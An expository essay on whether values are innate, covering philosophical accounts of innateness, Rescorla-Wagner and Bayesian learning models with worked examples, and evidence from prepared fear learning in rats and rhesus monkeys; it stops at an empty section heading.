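# Innate content and innate learning biases in the origin of values

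## What it means for a value to be innate

Human beings care about many things, including food, company, their children, fair treatment and their standing with the neighbours. Whether they learn to care about these things is part of an old dispute. Nativists hold that much of the human mind is in place without learning, while empiricists trace nearly all of it to experience. The dispute began over knowledge. Plato, Descartes and Leibniz thought people had some knowledge from birth, while Locke and Hume thought all of it came through experience. The early nativists struggled to explain where unlearned knowledge came from. Plato appealed to the soul's life before birth, and Descartes to God. Since Darwin, nativists have had a better answer, as the philosopher Carruthers notes in *Innateness in Mind*. People could have inherited such knowledge as a product of natural selection, and they could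 have inherited values in the same way.

A two-year-old girl sees another child fall over and cry. She stops playing, looks upset and brings over her own blanket. A year earlier she did nothing of the kind. Perhaps she was born with a concern for others in distress, and it showed once she could walk and could tell what had happened. That would be innate content, an evaluation she has without learning it. Or perhaps she was born without this concern but quick to acquire it, so that she learned it from a few episodes of seeing people hurt and comforted, though as many episodes with fallen leaves would never have taught her to care about leaves. That would be an innate learning bias. Or perhaps she started with only an innate reward. She found crying unpleasant to hear and smiles pleasant, and after many rounds of comforting others and being smiled at, she came to care how the other child felt.

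Content, bias and reward are all priors, meaning things a learner brings to her evidence. The value itself is innate only if she was born with the concern. Otherwise, she learned it with the help of an innate bias or reward.

### What counts as a value

Here, a value is something that an agent cares about for its own sake and that guides the agent's choices. If a girl fetches a blanket only because adults praise her for it, she values praise. Several simpler things look like values from the outside, and much of what psychologists can measure in infants is one of these.

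A newborn who starts crying when the baby in the next cot cries may be showing a reflex, a response set off by the sound without any choice. An expectation is different from a reflex, but it need not involve wanting anything either. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a 1985 experiment in which Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed four-month-olds a screen swinging through a half-circle until they were bored with it. The experimenters then put a block in the screen's path. In one showing, the screen stopped when it reached the block. In the other, they secretly removed the block and the screen swung all the way over, as if through a solid object. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, which the researchers took as a sign of surprise. Their longer looking doesn't show that they wanted the screen to stop. Likewise, an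 infant who stares when one puppet hits another might have expected something else without minding the hit.

An infant may prefer looking at one of two figures because it is brighter, stranger or more familiar to her, so this preference is also not enough to show a value. Better evidence of a value would be that she gives something up for it, as the girl gives up her game and her blanket.

A full moral judgment requires more than a value. Someone who judges that hitting is wrong holds that it is wrong for anyone, themselves included, and can usually say something about why. A two-year-old can care about a crying child without making such a judgment, and an adult can judge that he ought to help a stranger while feeling nothing. An innate concern for others would therefore not amount to an innate morality. For the same reason, differences in moral codes between societies are weaker evidence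 against an innate concern than they first appear.

### What "innate" means

Griffiths (2001) argued in *What is Innateness?* that the concept is "irretrievably confused" and that scientists should give it up. He objects that people who call a trait innate shift between three meanings: that it develops the same way in a wide range of environments, that every member of the species has it, or that it is an adaptation, something natural selection built and normal members are supposed to have.

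A trait can have one of these properties without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) gives examples. A water flea grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators as it develops, so the armour is an adaptation whose appearance depends on the surroundings. A disease caused by a missing gene may develop in every environment unless it is medically treated, yet it is not an adaptation and most people don't have it. In the girl's case, someone might find that toddlers everywhere comfort one another, call the behaviour innate for that reason, and then conclude that no upbringing could have prevented it, which doesn't follow.

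Griffiths blames the slide on folk essentialism, the intuitive belief that each species has an inner nature that makes its members what they are. He and his colleagues later tested how people use the word "innate", using descriptions of birdsong that varied in fixity, typicality and function. Evidence of either fixity or typicality alone was enough for people to call a song innate; function counted for less. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels put the same cases to scientists, who answered much as lay people did, though the sample was small. People answered more systematically once they saw how the cases differed.

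Samuels, a philosopher, had earlier proposed a more exact definition: innate traits are psychologically primitive, meaning that psychologists use them to explain other things but must leave it to biology to explain how people acquire them. In the version that Margolis and Laurence set out in *In Defense of Nativism*, a trait is innate for an organism if and only if (i) the organism does not acquire it by a psychological process, and (ii) the organism would acquire it in the normal course of events. The second condition rules out cases like Capgras syndrome, in which brain damage leaves someone convinced that an impostor has replaced their spouse. No psychological process produces the belief, but it plainly isn't innate.

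The word "normal" is a problem for Samuels's account. Depression is fairly common among teenagers and may have a purely biochemical cause, so it seems to pass both tests, yet no one thinks it is innate. The account also requires a firm line between psychological and biological explanation, which is hard to draw.

Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, defends the common-sense view that innate means not learned. This view needs some account of learning, and Ritchie offers two minimal conditions. A process counts as learning only if it takes in inputs that the environment causes and follows some rule for generalising from the information in them. His best example comes from vision. Early in a mammal's development, spontaneous bursts of activity sweep across the retina and tune the connections between the eyes and a relay station in the brain.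 The tuning follows the same kind of rule by which experience can rewire synapses, but it isn't learning because the input comes from inside the animal. In the tadpole of the frog *Xenopus*, the spontaneous bursts do not form waves, and visual experience tunes the connections instead, so there the tuning may be learned.

This report follows Ritchie and Carruthers in calling a value innate if its owner did not acquire it by learning. An innate value may still need normal development to appear, and it may change later. Brain damage and Jerry Fodor's imaginary pill, which gives whoever swallows it a command of Latin, may seem to be counterexamples, because their effects are unlearned but not innate. Ritchie replies that neither side in the dispute had such cases in mind. Questions of innateness arise where learning is a real possibility, and in those cases "unlearned" makes the relevant distinction.

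Suppose the girl had shown no concern for anyone until she saw one child fall, and cared about every hurt child from then on. Nativists would say that the episode triggered her concern, because it held too little information for her to have learned so much from it. Ritchie counts triggering as unlearned, but he concedes that one could also describe it as a specialised kind of learning that needs very little evidence. So the border between innate content and a very strong learning bias depends partly on how one describes the case.

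"Unlearned" is only one of the meanings of "innate" that Griffiths lists or implies. A writer who uses only that meaning, and never infers from it that a trait is fixed or universal without separate evidence, does not commit the error he describes. This answers Griffiths better than Cain does. Cain argues that the concept must be in good order because so many leading researchers rely on it, but if Griffiths is right about folk essentialism, we should expect them to rely on it anyway.

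### Whether the word explains anything

An older objection applies even to people who use the word "innate" carefully. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who founded ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour, called a behaviour innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, and developed fully in animals reared alone and without practice. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher might raise a songbird where it could not hear its own species and see what it sang the following spring.

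In 1953 the American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this approach. He collected cases in which a supposedly innate behaviour depended on feedback from the environment, even though animals raised in isolation showed it. A bird reared in silence still develops in an egg, is exposed to the temperature of the nest, and feels its own body move. Lehrman argued that a deprivation experiment shows only that the behaviour can develop without the factors the researcher removed. In his view, calling the behaviour innate adds nothing to an account of how it develops and discourages further research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tinbergen had come to agree by 1963 that deprivation experiments support only negative conclusions, and he called the term "innate" "heuristically harmful".

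Lorenz conceded that no trait is innate in itself, but he kept the word "innate" and applied it to the information behind a trait. When a woman's palms become callused, the information about where her skin gets rubbed comes from her surroundings. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in the places where their skin will be rubbed, so Lorenz argued that this information came through the genome, which selection had shaped.

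Present-day nativists answer Lehrman's charge more directly. Margolis and Laurence deny that nativists are lazy. They argue that anyone who says a trait is unlearned has to show it, and that nativists often go on to describe in detail the specialised systems they propose. Ritchie adds that a negative term works well for marking a contrast. The ornithological paper *Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* even blames opposition to the word for having "seriously hindered progress" in research on development, though it also rejects sorting adult behaviour into innate and learned.

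Lehrman seems right that calling a value "innate" never completes an explanation of it. If the girl did not learn her concern, something else produced it, and researchers still have to find out what. But calling her concern innate does rule out many explanations. It also implies that children with very different histories of being comforted, praised and scolded should all come to care, which could turn out to be false.

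### Why innate does not mean unalterable

Carruthers calls it a fallacy to infer that an innate trait is fixed, and distinguishes several ways in which such a trait can give way to experience. Some innate traits are defaults that later learning can reset. Bitter tastes, for example, are aversive from birth, yet people come to enjoy them, as they do chili. Other innate traits are biases, which persist but which a person can override with effort. Carruthers suggests that everyday intuitions about how objects move, which survive a physics course, may be of this sort. Still others are structured learning systems, whose function is to let experience fill in the detail.

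An innate concern for others could be a default, a bias, or a learning system. If it is a default, it might disappear in a child whom everyone punished for showing it. If it is a bias, a soldier or a surgeon would still feel it after training himself to ignore it. If it is a learning system, the system might supply the concern while the child learns who counts and what hurts them. Carruthers says that traits are changeable to different degrees, which have to be determined case by case.

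The converse error is just as easy. Adults seldom lose the accent they grew up with, and every bit of it is learned.

### Evidence for innateness

If "innate" just means "unlearned", then the properties that Griffiths accused people of confusing with innateness can count as evidence for it. Carruthers uses them this way, looking for traits that one would expect natural selection to have produced, that appear in people everywhere under varied conditions, and that show up in infants before they have had much chance to learn. He relies on the combination because each sign can mislead by itself.

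A value can be universal and still be learned. As the philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out, everyone believes that water quenches thirst, and everyone has learned it, because the lesson is available everywhere. Concern for others could be like that. Every infant who survives has had someone come when she cried, so children in every society have the chance to learn that distress calls for help. Early appearance leaves less opportunity for learning but doesn't rule it out, since even a two-year-old has had two years in which to learn. An innate value also need not appear early, because some unlearned traits develop later, for instance at puberty. Carruthers mostly leaves late-appearing traits aside because it is so hard to tell maturation from learning.

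Deprived rearing gives stronger evidence because it removes experiences the animal might have learned from. Margolis and Laurence cite Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels, which grew up without other squirrels or any solid object to handle. Given nuts, they went through the full routine of digging, burying and patting down, even on a bare floor. It is hard to see what they could have learned this from. Lehrman's caution still applies, though. Male brown-headed cowbirds develop their species' song without hearing other males, but the responses of females shape the song. The squirrels' behavior is good evidence because their environment was so abnormal, which is why the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi objects to defining innateness as reliable appearance in normal environments.

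No one can run this experiment on a child's concern for others, so researchers have to rely on studies of very young infants, differences in upbringing, and comparisons across societies and species.

### What both sides accept

Nativists and empiricists agree that some learning mechanisms must be innate. Something has to explain why children learn about the world and rocks don't, and children cannot have learned all of it. Even the empiricist philosopher W. V. Quine wrote that "the behaviorist is knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Margolis and Laurence conclude that the two sides really disagree about how many such mechanisms there are and how specialised they are. The most empiricist theories posit a few general mechanisms and attribute the variety in what people learn to the variety in their surroundings. The most nativist theories posit many mechanisms, each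 suited to a subject such as language, faces or number. Most theories fall somewhere between, and one can be a nativist about faces and an empiricist about chess.

A nativist can therefore accept that the girl learned to care. Carruthers's own theory of values is largely about innate systems for learning them. A nativist will deny that she learned to care in the same way she learned which cupboard holds the biscuits, whereas an empiricist says she did, given enough crying, comforting and smiles. But if the smiles were rewarding from the start, then part of what she was born with was already about other people.

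## Telling built-in content, learning biases and rewards apart

An equation from research on animal learning makes the difference between content, bias and reward easier to see. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that one event signals another, such as a tone that comes before food. Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, proposed a rule for how much the animal learns on each trial, when it meets the signal and finds out what follows. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, still ranked it as the most influential theory of such learning.

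### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

For a single signal, the rule is:

new V = V + αβ(λ − V)

V is the strength of the association, or roughly how strongly the signal makes the animal expect the outcome. λ (lambda) is the strength V would approach if the outcome kept following the signal, and it is higher for bigger outcomes. The animal's error is therefore λ − V. α (alpha) and β (beta) are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the error the animal corrects on one trial. α depends on the signal and is higher for signals that stand out, while β depends on the outcome.

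For the two-year-old who brings her blanket to a crying child, V is how much she cares about comforting people, and a trial is an episode in which she comforts someone and gets a smile. If she was born caring, V starts above zero, which is innate content. If she learns faster from episodes with people than from episodes with leaves, α is higher for people, which is an innate learning bias. If she likes smiles without having learned to, an innate reward sets λ.

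Suppose she starts with no concern at all, so V = 0, and set β and λ to 1. With an α of 0.3, the first episode closes 30% of the gap between V and λ, and V rises to 0.3. The second closes 30% of what remains, bringing V to 0.51, and after five episodes it is 0.83. If α for leaves is 0.05, five equally rewarding episodes with leaves bring V to only 0.23. But V for leaves would eventually approach 1 too, and after fifty episodes it is 0.92.

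A head start matters less than one might expect. A girl who begins at 0.5, again with an α of 0.3, reaches 0.92 after five episodes, against 0.83 for the girl who began at zero. After ten, they stand at 0.99 and 0.97. In general, after n trials,

V = λ − (λ − V₀)(1 − αβ)ⁿ

where V₀ is the starting value. Since (1 − αβ)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, V₀ gradually drops out. Starting content washes out, α changes only the speed, and λ alone sets where learning ends. If smiles were worth only 0.4 to both girls, both would end up at 0.4, and the one born caring more would come to care less.

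But a head start fades only with enough trials. With an α of 0.05, a head start of 0.5 is still 0.39 after five episodes. So even under this rule, innate content could matter throughout an animal's life if the animal learns slowly or seldom gets the chance to learn.

### Where the rule falls short

This is an illustration, not a theory of values. V measures what an animal expects, and an animal can expect food after a tone without caring about the tone. The rule is also flawed as an account of conditioning. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, called it "oversimplified, and even demonstrably incorrect in many ways", though still serviceable as a rough description.

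One problem for the rule is that some learning biases depend on which events are paired. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, cite the classic finding that rats more easily associate tastes with sickness, and lights and sounds with electric shock. No choice of α and β can produce this pattern. If rats learned faster about tastes because tastes had a higher α, they should also learn faster about tastes when shock follows. The rule would need a separate learning rate for every pairing. Seligman (1980) similarly argued from taste aversion that evolution has prepared animals for some associations, left them unprepared for others and "contraprepared" them for still others, and that the laws of learning may differ between these cases.

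Whether experience erases starting content also depends on how the learner stores it. Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016), in *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, simulated populations of 100 agents that chose among ten options, some of them potentially fatal. Each agent learned the worth of the options by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.3. It also inherited a number for each option, which was added to the learned worth at each choice and which learning never changed. If two options have the same learned worth and only one has an inherited bonus of 2, an agent picks that one about 7.4 times as often, however long it has been learning. Experience can outweigh the bonus only if the other option's learned worth is more than 2 higher.

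Lindström and colleagues call the inherited number "preparedness". It is a preference, not a speed of learning, so it counts as innate content under the definitions used so far. In their simulations, preparedness made agents worse at foraging but more likely to survive in dangerous surroundings, and it evolved reliably even where most agents also learned from one another. It helps because an agent's first encounter with a predator may kill it, and fast learning (a high α) only helps an agent that survives the encounter.

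### The Bayesian version

Bayesian models describe a learner as assigning a probability to each of several hypotheses. The prior probability of a hypothesis is its probability before the learner sees the evidence, and its likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, states that the new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood. With two hypotheses, updating is simplest in odds. The learner multiplies the prior odds of the first hypothesis against the second by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under the first than under the second.

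Suppose the girl is working out whether people who cry want comforting or want to be left alone, and each observation is four times as likely if they want comforting. If her prior for comforting is 0.2, the odds are 1 to 4. One observation makes them even, and a second makes them 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If her prior is 0.001, the odds start at 1 to 999 and she needs five observations to pass 0.5. So with a prior 200 times smaller, she needs only three more observations. Even with a prior of one in a trillion, she would need just twenty.

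A prior can keep its influence however much evidence a learner sees, in two situations. The first is when the prior is exactly zero, as it is for a learner that cannot entertain an idea at all, because multiplying zero by any likelihood still gives zero. The second is when the evidence fits the competing hypotheses equally well. If a child meets only her own family, everything she sees fits "people want comforting" as well as it fits "my family want comforting", unless she treats the absence of strangers as a clue. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so she will go on favouring whichever idea she favoured at the start. Built-in content can therefore permanently affect how people extend a value to cases they have never met, even if it has no lasting effect on the cases they meet every day.

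In a Bayesian learner, the same prior sets both what the animal first expects and how fast it learns, so content and learning speed are also less separate than in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes a Bayesian version of the rule, the Kalman filter, in which the animal has an estimate of each association and some uncertainty about it. The more uncertain the animal is, the more it changes its estimate when it is wrong. For a single signal, if the initial uncertainty (as a variance) equals the noise in the outcomes, the first trial closes half the gap between the estimate and the outcome. If the initial uncertainty is a tenth of the noise, the first trial closes only 9% of it. An animal born nearly certain of an association would therefore learn about it more slowly than one born with no idea.

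A person's prior may be learned rather than innate, and models of human thinking usually trace it to that person's own past. *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* explains that in evolutionary models, a prior instead reflects the environments an animal's ancestors lived in, and need not be psychological knowledge. For example, a species that has long lived among predators may grow defences unless it gets strong evidence of safety.

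Colombo's main example is the assumption that light comes from above, which people use to tell bumps from dents by their shading. In one experiment, adults judged shapes that seemed to be lit from the side, and touching the shapes confirmed this. Their assumption shifted towards the side, and the shift carried over to a different task. Colombo takes this as evidence against an innate prior, if "innate" means rigid. But experience can alter an innate assumption, so the experiment doesn't show where this one came from. In an older study that he cites, chickens raised in cages lit from below still behaved as if light came from overhead, which is hard to explain by learning, at least in chickens. Colombo is still right that nativists and empiricists can both accept Bayesian priors and disagree about how people get them.

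### Why every learner needs a bias

Evidence from the past always fits more than one prediction about the future, so something else has to make a learner choose between them. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this "bias" in 1980. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from fitting the examples already seen. Machine-learning researchers usually call it inductive bias.

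Suppose comforting has gone well for the girl with her brother and a friend, but she hasn't yet tried it on a stranger, a dog or a doll. Each of these could go well or badly, so there are eight possible combinations of outcomes. If she predicts that all three will go well, she gets half her predictions right on average across the eight. She also averages half if she predicts that all three will go badly, or guesses by hair colour. She can do better only if some combinations are more likely than others and her way of generalising suits the likely ones.

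David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Loosely, when any two learning algorithms are compared on unseen cases, each does better than the other on equally many possible targets. This holds even if one algorithm picks whichever method has predicted best on held-out data and the other picks whichever has predicted worst.

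The discovery that children have learning biases proves very little by itself, since a learner without any could not get beyond what it had already seen. The theorems also don't establish where the bias has to be. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) point out that the theorems model algorithms as working from data alone, so any bias must be inherent in the algorithm. Many standard algorithms also take a model as an input, in effect a set of answers to consider, and the bias is in that model. A child might likewise have a very general way of learning and get her candidate answers from elsewhere, including from what she has learned before. Both sides accept that some first bias cannot have been learned, but it could be as broad as a tendency to treat similar things alike.

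A nativist about values has to show, for example, that children learn to care about people more readily than about other things that are equally noticeable and rewarding. Even a weak bias can matter, because its effect can grow as each generation learns from the last.

### Four tests

Experimenters can observe an animal's behaviour before it has any relevant experience, compare learning speeds, remove the reward, or reverse what the animal has learned. In the simple case, the three kinds of prior (built-in content, learning biases and rewards) should give different results.

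| Test | Innate content | Innate learning bias | Innate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour before relevant experience | The value already shows | No value yet | No value yet, but the animal responds to the reward itself |
| Speed of learning | A head start, then ordinary speed | Faster for some signals or pairings than for others | Learning about whatever leads to the reward |
| No reward from the outset | The value shows anyway, though it may fade | No value forms | No value forms |
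| Reversal | The animal starts from its built-in preference and may drift back to it | Favoured pairings are quick to learn in either direction | The value follows the reward to its new place |

**Behaviour before experience.** Fruit flies without previous experience prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a substance in citrus. This preference helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. Versace and Vallortigara recommend studying insects and newly hatched chicks because they can act almost at once and experimenters can control everything they have seen, whereas human infants can do very little at birth. Lehrman's caution still applies to hatchlings, since ducklings prefer the calls of their own species partly because they have heard their own calls inside the egg.

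**Speed of learning.** Learning speed is best measured separately from any initial preference. In *Innate and learnt color preferences in the common green-eyed white butterfly*, Muñoz-Galicia, Castillo-Guevara and Lara (2021) first let naïve butterflies choose among artificial flowers of four colours, then tested in another experiment how well butterflies could link colours with rewards. Where both effects could be present, the shape of the learning curves helps to distinguish them. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a head start produces a gap between the curves that is widest at the beginning and then shrinks. If the curves differ only in speed, the gap starts at zero and, with learning rates (α) of 0.3 and 0.05, grows to about 0.62 after six trials before slowly closing.

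In *Visual and olfactory associative learning in the malaria vector Anopheles gambiae*, female mosquitoes learned which of two patterned feeders offered unsalted blood. They did better when that feeder was the chequered one, and this advantage was present throughout training and did not change significantly. That looks more like a liking for chequers than faster learning about them. But the sessions lasted only about ten minutes, so a small difference in learning speed could have gone unnoticed.

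Stronger evidence of a learning bias comes from fruit flies that evolved one in the laboratory. Aimee Dunlap told her university's news site (UMSL, 2014) that she and her colleague Stephens kept populations of flies in environments where either odour or colour was the more reliable guide. Over dozens of generations, some populations came to learn better about odour than about colour, and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted. Because the populations differed in ancestry, the experimenters had good reason to explain the difference in learning by inheritance.

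Most studies cannot control ancestry, so a difference in learning speed may have causes other than an innate bias. Pearce and Bouton describe how animals learn more slowly about a signal they have already met many times with nothing following it. A child who learns slowly about leaves may likewise have seen a lot of leaves. Pearce and Bouton also describe Leon Kamin's experiment in which rats learned that one signal came before a shock. When Kamin then added a second signal and gave the same shock, the rats learned very little about the second signal because they already expected the shock.

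Animals may also have learned more than their behavior shows. Rescorla paired an orange light and a tone with the same grain, and his pigeons pecked at the light but not at the tone. They seem to have learned about the tone too, because when he used the light and the tone in place of grain to teach the birds about other lights, both worked about equally well.

**Taking away the reward.** If an animal has never had the reward, λ has always been zero, and V stays at zero whatever α is. A value that appears anyway must have come from built-in content or from some other reward. Removing the reward later tests whether the behavior still depends on it. Rescorla taught rats that some signals came before food pellets and others before sugar water, then made one food repellent by pairing it with a drug that made the rats ill. The rats responded much less to the signals for that food. Likewise, if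 the girl would stop comforting people once smiles meant nothing to her, she was doing it for the smiles. If she would carry on, she values comforting for its own sake, but she could have been born that way or have come to it through years of smiles.

It is just as hard to tell whether the reward itself is innate. The tone in the pigeon experiment worked as a reward only because the birds had learned that grain followed it. Smiles might work as a reward for infants because they often come before milk. To show that smiles are an innate reward, researchers would have to find that they reinforce an infant's behavior before she has had the chance to connect them with anything else she likes.

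**Reversal.** An experimenter can swap which signal brings the reward and see how easily the animal changes. Learned associations can survive the swap, so an old preference that survives it isn't necessarily innate. In another of Rescorla's experiments, rats went through 28 days in which a signal that used to bring food brought nothing. Long before the end, they responded to it no more than to a signal that had never brought food. But when he presented it together with a third signal that the rats still trusted, they responded far more than to the third signal alone, which showed that they had kept the old association even though they had stopped acting on it.

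Running the reversal in both directions would help. If each group goes back to what it learned first, the experimenter is seeing memory, but if both groups go back to the same preference, that preference was probably there before the training.

### When one trial is enough

These tests are hardest to apply when a learning bias is extremely strong. Simply Psychology's *Biological Preparedness* describes how Seligman ranked associations by how much training they need, placing those that an animal learns in a single trial at the prepared end. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, single-trial learning means that αβ = 1, so V jumps from zero to λ at once. Such an animal might not differ in any useful sense from one that had the value all along.

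One-trial learning from a high α still differs from innate content before the trial, and it should also differ afterwards. An animal that corrects its whole error on every trial will unlearn just as fast, so a single trial without the outcome should bring V back to zero. Prepared fears generally don't disappear that quickly. They form more easily than ordinary fears and also last longer; rhesus monkeys' fear of snakes is the usual example. A value that forms in one trial and then resists many contrary trials cannot come from a high α alone. Either the animal learns and unlearns at different rates, or the trial triggered innate content.

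An experimenter can decide between these by changing what happens in the single trial. Suppose one child first sees comforting go well, and another first sees the hurt child push the comforter away. If the two come to opposite conclusions, they learned from what they saw, even though they saw it only once. If both come to care, and would also have done so after seeing a loud fall with no comforting, then the episode only triggered their concern.

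The distinction is less sharp for a Bayesian learner. With a likelihood ratio of 4, one observation raises the probability of an idea above 0.5 only if its prior was already above 0.2. A one-trial learner must therefore have considered the idea fairly likely beforehand, unless the observation was unusually strong evidence. Such a learner might even act on the idea before the trial. Colombo notes that a Bayesian agent chooses by weighing how likely each possibility is against how bad a mistake would be. An animal that assigns a probability of 0.2 to snakes being dangerous should avoid the first snake it meets if a bite is more than five times as bad as a detour. Its behaviour would look like a built-in fear of snakes, even though it was born with only a suspicion that they are dangerous and a strong dislike of pain.

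## Prepared learning of fears

In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats sweet water that set off a flash of light and a click whenever a rat licked it. They gave some rats electric shocks when they drank and made others ill with X-rays. They then tested the rats separately with sweet water and with water without sweetener that set off the light and click. The rats that had been shocked avoided the water with the light and click but not the sweet water, and the rats that had been ill did the opposite.

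A single learning rate for each signal cannot produce this pattern. Several journals rejected the paper, and one reviewer complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and the rats linked size with shock and taste with illness. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, but later research supplied them. Rats even learn to avoid a taste when the illness comes four to six hours later. Researchers have not found learning after such a long delay in other situations.

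### Seligman's theory of phobias

In 1970, Martin Seligman argued that animals learn some associations more easily than others. Learning theorists since Pavlov had assumed that an animal could link any signal with any outcome about equally easily. A year later, Seligman used his idea of prepared learning to explain why people are far more likely to have a phobia of snakes or heights than of guns or electrical sockets, which are at least as likely to hurt them today. He proposed that evolution had prepared people to learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors.

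*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) describes studies in which raters scored patients' phobias from 1, for things unlikely ever to have endangered people before modern technology, to 5, for things that probably did under most circumstances. Most of the phobias scored 4 or 5 in studies of 69 patients in London, 88 in Sri Lanka and 49 in Scotland. That fits Seligman's theory, but it doesn't show how the patients got their phobias, because parents and folk tales also warn children about snakes.

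Seligman's theory also predicts that people acquire prepared fears quickly, often in a single trial. The learning should be selective, so people should learn to fear a snake when it comes before something painful, but not when it comes before just anything. The fears should also be slow to extinguish, meaning they fade slowly when the feared object keeps appearing and nothing bad follows. Seligman and his colleague Joanne Hager expected reasoning to have little effect on these fears, because they thought prepared learning depends on evolutionarily older parts of the brain.

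### How monkeys come to fear snakes

Experiments on people can't test these predictions very well, because nearly every adult has heard that snakes are dangerous and ethics committees wouldn't let researchers give volunteers a phobia. Laboratory monkeys, however, can grow up without ever seeing a snake.

In 1980 Susan Mineka, R. Keir and V. Price tested 10 wild-reared and 10 laboratory-reared rhesus monkeys for fear of snakes. PsychTable's *Wariness Around Snakes* reproduces their summary. The researchers put food on the far side of a live snake, a toy snake or another snake-like object and watched whether each monkey would reach for it. Most of the wild-reared monkeys showed considerable fear, while most of the laboratory-reared ones reacted only very mildly. So rhesus monkeys do not seem to have a strong innate fear of snakes. Once they have the fear, it is hard to remove. The researchers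 gave eight of the wild-reared monkeys seven sessions of flooding, or prolonged exposure to the thing they feared. The monkeys reached for the food sooner as the sessions went on, but only three of the eight showed a large and lasting change.

The wild-reared monkeys came from India, where many snakes are venomous. Few monkeys would survive a bite to learn from it, so Mineka and her colleagues suspected that monkeys learn the fear from one another. In 1984 they let laboratory-reared monkeys watch wild-reared ones react with terror to real and toy snakes and calmly to wooden blocks. Öhman and Mineka report that the observers soon feared snakes nearly as much as the monkeys they had watched. Their fear reached full strength after about eight minutes of watching a frightened monkey and was no weaker three months later. Observers learned the fear equally well whether or not they knew the monkey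 they watched.

This could still have been ordinary learning, if monkeys come to fear anything that frightens another monkey. To test whether they do, Michael Cook and Mineka edited videotape to make monkeys appear terrified of something harmless (*Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, 1989). They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or brightly coloured silk flowers. One of the two monkeys had grown up in the laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by observation in an earlier experiment.

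Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys watched these tapes over 12 sessions. Each saw 144 minutes of fear in all, and the two groups saw exactly the same fearful behaviour towards different objects. Afterwards each monkey had to reach over a toy snake or the flowers to get food, while observers recorded how long it took and any of 12 signs of distress, such as grimacing or clutching the cage. The monkeys that had seen fear of snakes now took much longer to reach over a snake than over a wooden block, and showed more distress. The monkeys that had seen fear of flowers still reached over flowers as quickly as before.

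Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit in a second experiment with 20 monkeys. Each tape showed a monkey that was terrified of one toy and calm around the other. Observers that saw fear of the crocodile came to fear it too, while those that saw fear of the rabbit came to fear neither toy and were slightly calmer around the rabbit than at the start.

The second group also helps test another explanation, selective sensitisation, which holds that monkeys have a built-in fear of reptiles that stays hidden until something upsets them. The monkeys in this group had seen a crocodile and a terrified monkey in every session and still did not fear the crocodile, so being upset was not enough, and they would have had to see the fear directed at it. The result was slightly less clear in a similar experiment with snakes and flowers (Cook and Mineka, 1990). Two of the 13 monkeys that saw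 fear of flowers and calm around snakes still showed signs of fearing snakes.

### Why visibility is not enough

Cook and Mineka ran a further experiment to test whether the monkeys had simply noticed the snakes more or found them easier to learn about. The flowers were more eye-catching to humans, but perhaps not to monkeys. This time, the same video images of snakes and flowers signaled when the monkeys could get food, and the monkeys learned about the flowers as readily as about the snakes. Snakes therefore had an advantage when monkeys were learning what to fear but not when they were learning about food, much as tastes had an advantage for Garcia's rats only when illness followed.

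The monkeys had never before seen a real or artificial snake, crocodile, rabbit or flower. Together with the food experiment, this is strong evidence for an innate learning bias. It is better evidence than any from human adults, who have years of experience before they enter the laboratory.

The psychologist Graham Davey objected that all the fear on the tapes was originally fear of a snake. Vervet monkeys react differently to different predators. If rhesus monkeys do too, the observer monkeys may have recognised a snake reaction and ignored it when it seemed to be directed at flowers. Öhman and Mineka reply that there is no evidence that rhesus monkeys have such signals, and that such signals would only strengthen the case for an evolutionary explanation. The second reply works only if the monkeys did not learn the signals from their elders, and Davey suggested that they might have. A better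 answer is that monkeys also learned to fear a crocodile by watching fear that a snake had caused, so whatever they recognised was broader than "snake".

In 1986 Mineka and Cook reported that they could immunise monkeys against learning a fear of snakes from a frightened one by first letting them watch another monkey behave calmly around snakes. This looks more like learning from evidence than the triggering of a built-in fear.

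Nobody knows how a monkey that has never seen a snake recognizes one. It might have a built-in picture of a snake, or it might respond to simpler features. Researchers have linked people's fear of animals to sliminess, sudden movement and strangeness, but Cook and Mineka's toys were rubber and lay still. Cook and Mineka suggested testing turtles, which are reptiles but were never predators of monkeys, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. Their comparisons covered only two kinds of reptile, one kind of flower and one rabbit. The television also kept them from seeing where the observer monkeys were looking.

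### The fear module

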